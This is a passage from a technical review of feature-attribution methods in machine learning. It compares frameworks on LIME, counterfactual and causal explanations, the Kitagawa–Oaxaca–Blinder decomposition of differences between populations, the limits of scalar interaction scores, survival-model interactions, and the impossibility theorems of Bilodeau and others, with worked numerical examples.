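In *Explaining by Removing*, Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020) introduced the three choices of removal rule, behaviour and summary, and used them to describe 26 methods. Their framework also includes methods that return a set of important features instead of scores. Gevaert and Saeys cover fewer methods so that they can prove theorems about scores. Fumagalli and colleagues allow fewer removal rules and weights, but they connect some gradient methods to the decomposition through Taylor terms. Gevaert and Saeys leave Integrated Gradients to future work because it uses slopes between the baseline and the input, and the reduced predictions do not determine those slopes.

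The frameworks also differ in how fully they cover LIME. Covert and colleagues include it. Gevaert and Saeys include it for tabular data under certain conditions, but not in general for images. Fumagalli and colleagues describe it as "not fully covered" because it relies on a distance measure.

LIME masks random sets of features, gives more weight to masked inputs that are close to the original, and fits a linear model whose coefficients are the scores. With ordinary weighted least squares, each coefficient is a weighted sum of the explained model's outputs, and the distance measure only helps to set the weights. LIME therefore meets Gevaert and Saeys's definition if the masks and their weights do not depend on the explained model or the input.

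We can also work out which effect LIME measures. Suppose it uses every possible mask, and each removed feature multiplies the mask's weight by q. The coefficient of feature i is then its average contribution when each other feature is present with probability t = 1/(1 + q). This is the function g(t) that connected the pure, partial and full effects. For the running example:

| q | t | Features 1 and 2 (each) | Feature 3 |
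|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (distance ignored) | 0.5 | 1.75 | 1.25 |
| 0.5 | 0.67 | 2.11 | 1.44 |
| close to 0 | close to 1 | close to 3 | close to 2 |

The first row contains the Banzhaf values, and the last row approaches the full effects. The distance setting therefore controls how much of the interactions LIME counts. KernelSHAP's weights would give the Shapley values, 1.83 and 1.33.

The theory does not cover some versions of LIME. If LIME keeps only a few features, the selection depends on the model's outputs, so the scores are no longer linear in the model. If it measures distance between actual feature values, the weights change with the input. LIME first divides images into segments, whose number and position differ between images, but the calculation above still applies to a single image with fixed segments as the players.

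So plain LIME is a removal-based score, but it is usually not a pure, partial or full effect. Each description is correct within its own framework.

### Counterfactual and causal questions

A counterfactual explanation gives a changed input that would have led to a different decision, such as the same loan application with a higher income. Fumagalli and colleagues exclude such explanations, as do Sarpong and Commey in their taxonomy. Gevaert and Saeys leave them to future work.

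Scores at one input are not enough to find a counterfactual. The models F = x1 and G = x1³ both output 1 at x1 = 1 and 0 at a baseline of 0, so feature 1 scores 1 in each. To bring the output down to 0.5, we have to lower x1 to 0.5 in the first model and to about 0.79 in the second. We could find these values from the components if we had them as functions over the whole range of x1.

Causal questions need information from outside the model. As Janzing and colleagues argued, marginal removal shows how the model responds when we set one of its inputs. It does not show what would happen to a customer who earned more, since earning more might also change the customer's savings. Causal Shapley values fit the framework of Gevaert and Saeys because they change only the removal rule, but that rule requires a causal graph, which the analyst has to supply. Sarpong and Commey warn that people rarely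 state the assumptions behind causal readings of attribution scores, and that these assumptions hold even more rarely.

### Why two populations differ

If patients die less often at hospital K than at hospital H, K may have healthier patients or provide better care. Economists separate such causes with the Kitagawa–Oaxaca–Blinder decomposition. It fits a linear model to each population, then splits the difference in average outcomes into a part due to differences in the features and a part due to differences in how the outcome relates to the features.

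*Common Functional Decompositions Can Misattribute Differences in Outcomes Between Populations* (Quintero, Stephenson and colleagues, 2025) examines the effect of replacing the linear terms with functional components. For each component, the extended method subtracts hospital H's version from hospital K's and averages the difference over H's patients. If the outcome depends on the features in the same way at both hospitals, every average difference should be zero.

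In the counterexample, F = x1 + x2 at both hospitals and the features are independent. Both features average zero at both hospitals, except that feature 1 averages μ at hospital K. The components come from Hooker's version of the functional ANOVA.

| Component | Hospital H | Hospital K | K minus H, averaged over H's patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 0 | μ | μ |
| Feature 1 | x1 | x1 − μ | −μ |
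| Feature 2 | x2 | x2 | 0 |

The differences add up to zero, so the total is correct. But an analyst looking at feature 1 would conclude that the hospitals differ in how they treat the condition it measures, when only their patients differ. Accumulated local effects have the same problem for F = x1x2.

Quintero and colleagues prove that a decomposition avoids this error if it does not depend on the feature distribution. Baseline removal therefore avoids the error if both populations share one baseline. Using each population's own mean as its baseline reintroduces the error, because it gives exactly the components in the table. Quintero and colleagues also conjecture that every reasonable additive decomposition that depends on the feature distribution can make the error.

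Even with a shared baseline, the analyst has to choose one group as the reference. Quintero, Shreekumar and colleagues (2026), in *Do covariates explain why these groups differ?*, show that this choice can reverse the conclusion. They compared hospital deaths of men and women in 139 subsets of intensive-care data. Switching the reference group reversed the sign of at least one part of the explanation in 27 subsets with linear regression and in 76 with TabPFN, the pretrained network for tables. The reversals were significant at the 5% level in 2 of the 27 subsets and 19 of the 76.

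Among patients with a moderately raised heart rate, mortality was 3.5 percentage points higher for men. With women as the reference, differences in the patients' measurements accounted for 2.1 of those points. With men as the reference, they accounted for −0.7 points, which was not significantly different from zero. The paper sensibly recommends reporting the results with each reference group.

### Interactions that one number cannot represent

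In *The Representational Limit of Scalar Interactions*, Aghilar, Fidanza and colleagues (2026) argue that a single signed score for a pair of features cannot separate synergy from redundancy. Their example is a model that outputs 1 when an odd number of its three binary features are 1. Each feature is equally likely to be 0 or 1, so knowing only two of them does not help predict the output. Knowing all three reduces the squared-error loss by 1/2, and the only non-zero Möbius coefficient is m(123) = 1/2.

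They prove that some indices give every pair a score of zero, which hides the cooperation, while others give pairs 1/4 or −1/4, which suggests pairwise interactions that do not exist. They place Shapley–Taylor and Faith-SHAP in the first group, but this is true only if the explanation also scores the triple. If it stops at pairs, Shapley–Taylor gives each pair a third of the three-way interaction, which is 1/6 here, and Faith-SHAP gives each pair half, which is 1/4.

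Aghilar and colleagues propose three numbers for each feature, based on how much the feature reduces the loss in different contexts, meaning different sets of other known features:

- **Uniqueness** is the smallest reduction in any context.
- **Redundancy** is the reduction when the feature is used alone, minus the smallest.
- **Synergy** is the largest reduction, minus the reduction when the feature is used alone.

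In the example, every feature has a uniqueness of 0, a redundancy of 0 and a synergy of 1/2. The method has to search all contexts for these extremes, and an incomplete search can overestimate uniqueness.

The example is evidence against stopping at pairs, but not against the decomposition, which represents the model exactly with one coefficient. The paper notes that its theorem is not a universal impossibility result. The earlier model that outputs 1 if at least two of three features are 1 is a better argument for reporting several numbers, because each pair's interactions of +1 and −1 cancel. Reporting the largest positive and negative interactions separately, as Aghilar and colleagues also suggest, would show both.

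### Predictions that change over time

Survival models predict when an event such as death will occur, so their output is a curve over time. Langbein and colleagues decompose the prediction at each time, so each component is also a curve. Their algorithm, SurvSHAP-IQ, estimates Shapley interactions at each time. The decomposition therefore extends to these models, but its interactions depend on which output we decompose.

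Survival models can output the hazard, which is the current risk among those who have survived so far, or the probability of surviving beyond a given time. In a Cox model, a standard survival model, the logarithm of the hazard is usually a sum of separate feature effects. Langbein and colleagues prove that even with such a sum, decomposing the hazard or the survival probability yields interactions between features.

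Suppose two risk factors each double the hazard at all times, and removing one means setting it to "absent". The hazard is then at its baseline with neither factor present, twice the baseline with either one alone, and four times the baseline with both. The survival probability is e^(−H), where H is the hazard accumulated so far.

| Output | Interaction when both factors are present |
|---|---|
| Logarithm of the hazard | 0 |
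| Hazard, as a multiple of the baseline | 4 − 2 − 2 + 1 = 1 |
| Survival probability early on (baseline H = 0.1) | −0.06 |
| Survival probability later (baseline H = 1) | 0.12 |

The interaction in the survival probability changes sign over time, although each factor's effect on the hazard is constant. Interactions in a classifier can also depend on the output scale, which may be probability or log odds. Anyone who claims that a model contains an interaction should therefore state the output scale.

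### Choosing a method for a question

Even a complete classification of methods might not help a rejected loan applicant find out whether a slightly higher income would improve the decision. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau et al., 2022) shows that many popular scores cannot be used on their own to determine this.

Their theorem covers methods that are linear and complete (the scores add up to the difference between the prediction and a reference value). Shapley values and Integrated Gradients meet both conditions. The theorem also assumes a flexible class of models, such as functions with many linear pieces. For any score a feature could receive, and any way the output could depend on that feature near the explained input, the class contains a model with both. A test that uses only the score therefore cannot do better than random guessing at whether the output rises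 or falls with the feature.

One feature is enough to see why. Let the input be x1 = 1 and the baseline 0, and compare two models:

- F = x1.
- G = 3x1 up to x1 = 0.5, and 2 − x1 above it.

Both models output 0 at the baseline and 1 at the input, so every complete method with this baseline gives feature 1 a score of 1. Yet a small increase in x1 raises F and lowers G. The score correctly describes the change from the baseline, but the applicant asked about a small change from the present value. The plain gradient, which is not complete, correctly describes that small change, with +1 for F and −1 for G. An ICE curve would also show the difference between the models.

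Sarpong and Commey summarise the result as showing that no attribution method can satisfy a small set of reasonable requirements at once. Their summary is broader than the theorem, which limits what users can infer from linear and complete scores.

Other impossibility results rest on different assumptions. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) shows that scores for single features can fail even for simple functions with one group of correlated features, and gives a positive result for scores for groups of features. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that no ranking of correlated features can be faithful, stable and complete all at once. Here, "complete" means that the ranking orders every pair of features. For example, if two features are nearly identical, one training run may produce F = x1 and another F = x2. A ranking that is faithful to each model has to change between runs, while one that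 stays the same has to misrepresent a model or leave the features tied.

The best reply to these results is to state the task first and choose the quantity afterwards. For the bank's model, this could look as follows:

| Question | Suitable quantity |
|---|---|
| Would a slightly higher income raise the predicted risk? | slope at the input, or the ICE curve for income |
| How does the prediction differ from what it would be with the median income? | full effect with the median as the baseline |
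| Which changes would get this loan approved? | counterfactual search |
| How much worse would predictions be if the income field held another customer's value? | permutation importance |

Recent classifications provide only part of this link between tasks and methods. The four questions of Fumagalli and colleagues start from the user's goal, but the user still has to work out how much of the interactions that goal involves. The functional axioms of Gevaert and Saeys help when a task implies a strict requirement. For example, an auditor who needs unused features to score zero can rule out conditional Shapley values, but would still have to choose between marginal Shapley values and occlusion.

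The 2026 taxonomy by Sarpong and Commey describes methods by five choices: the value function, the reference, the path, the distribution of perturbations and the rule for passing scores through a network. It also proposes a checklist for reporting these choices. Reporting them makes a calculation reproducible, but they don't include the question the user wants to answer. Sarpong and Commey argue that asking which of two conflicting explanations is correct usually amounts to asking which axioms one prefers. But once the user states a task, one explanation often suits it better. For the applicant who asked about a small increase in income, the gradient gives the right direction for both F and G, while the Shapley value does not distinguish between them.
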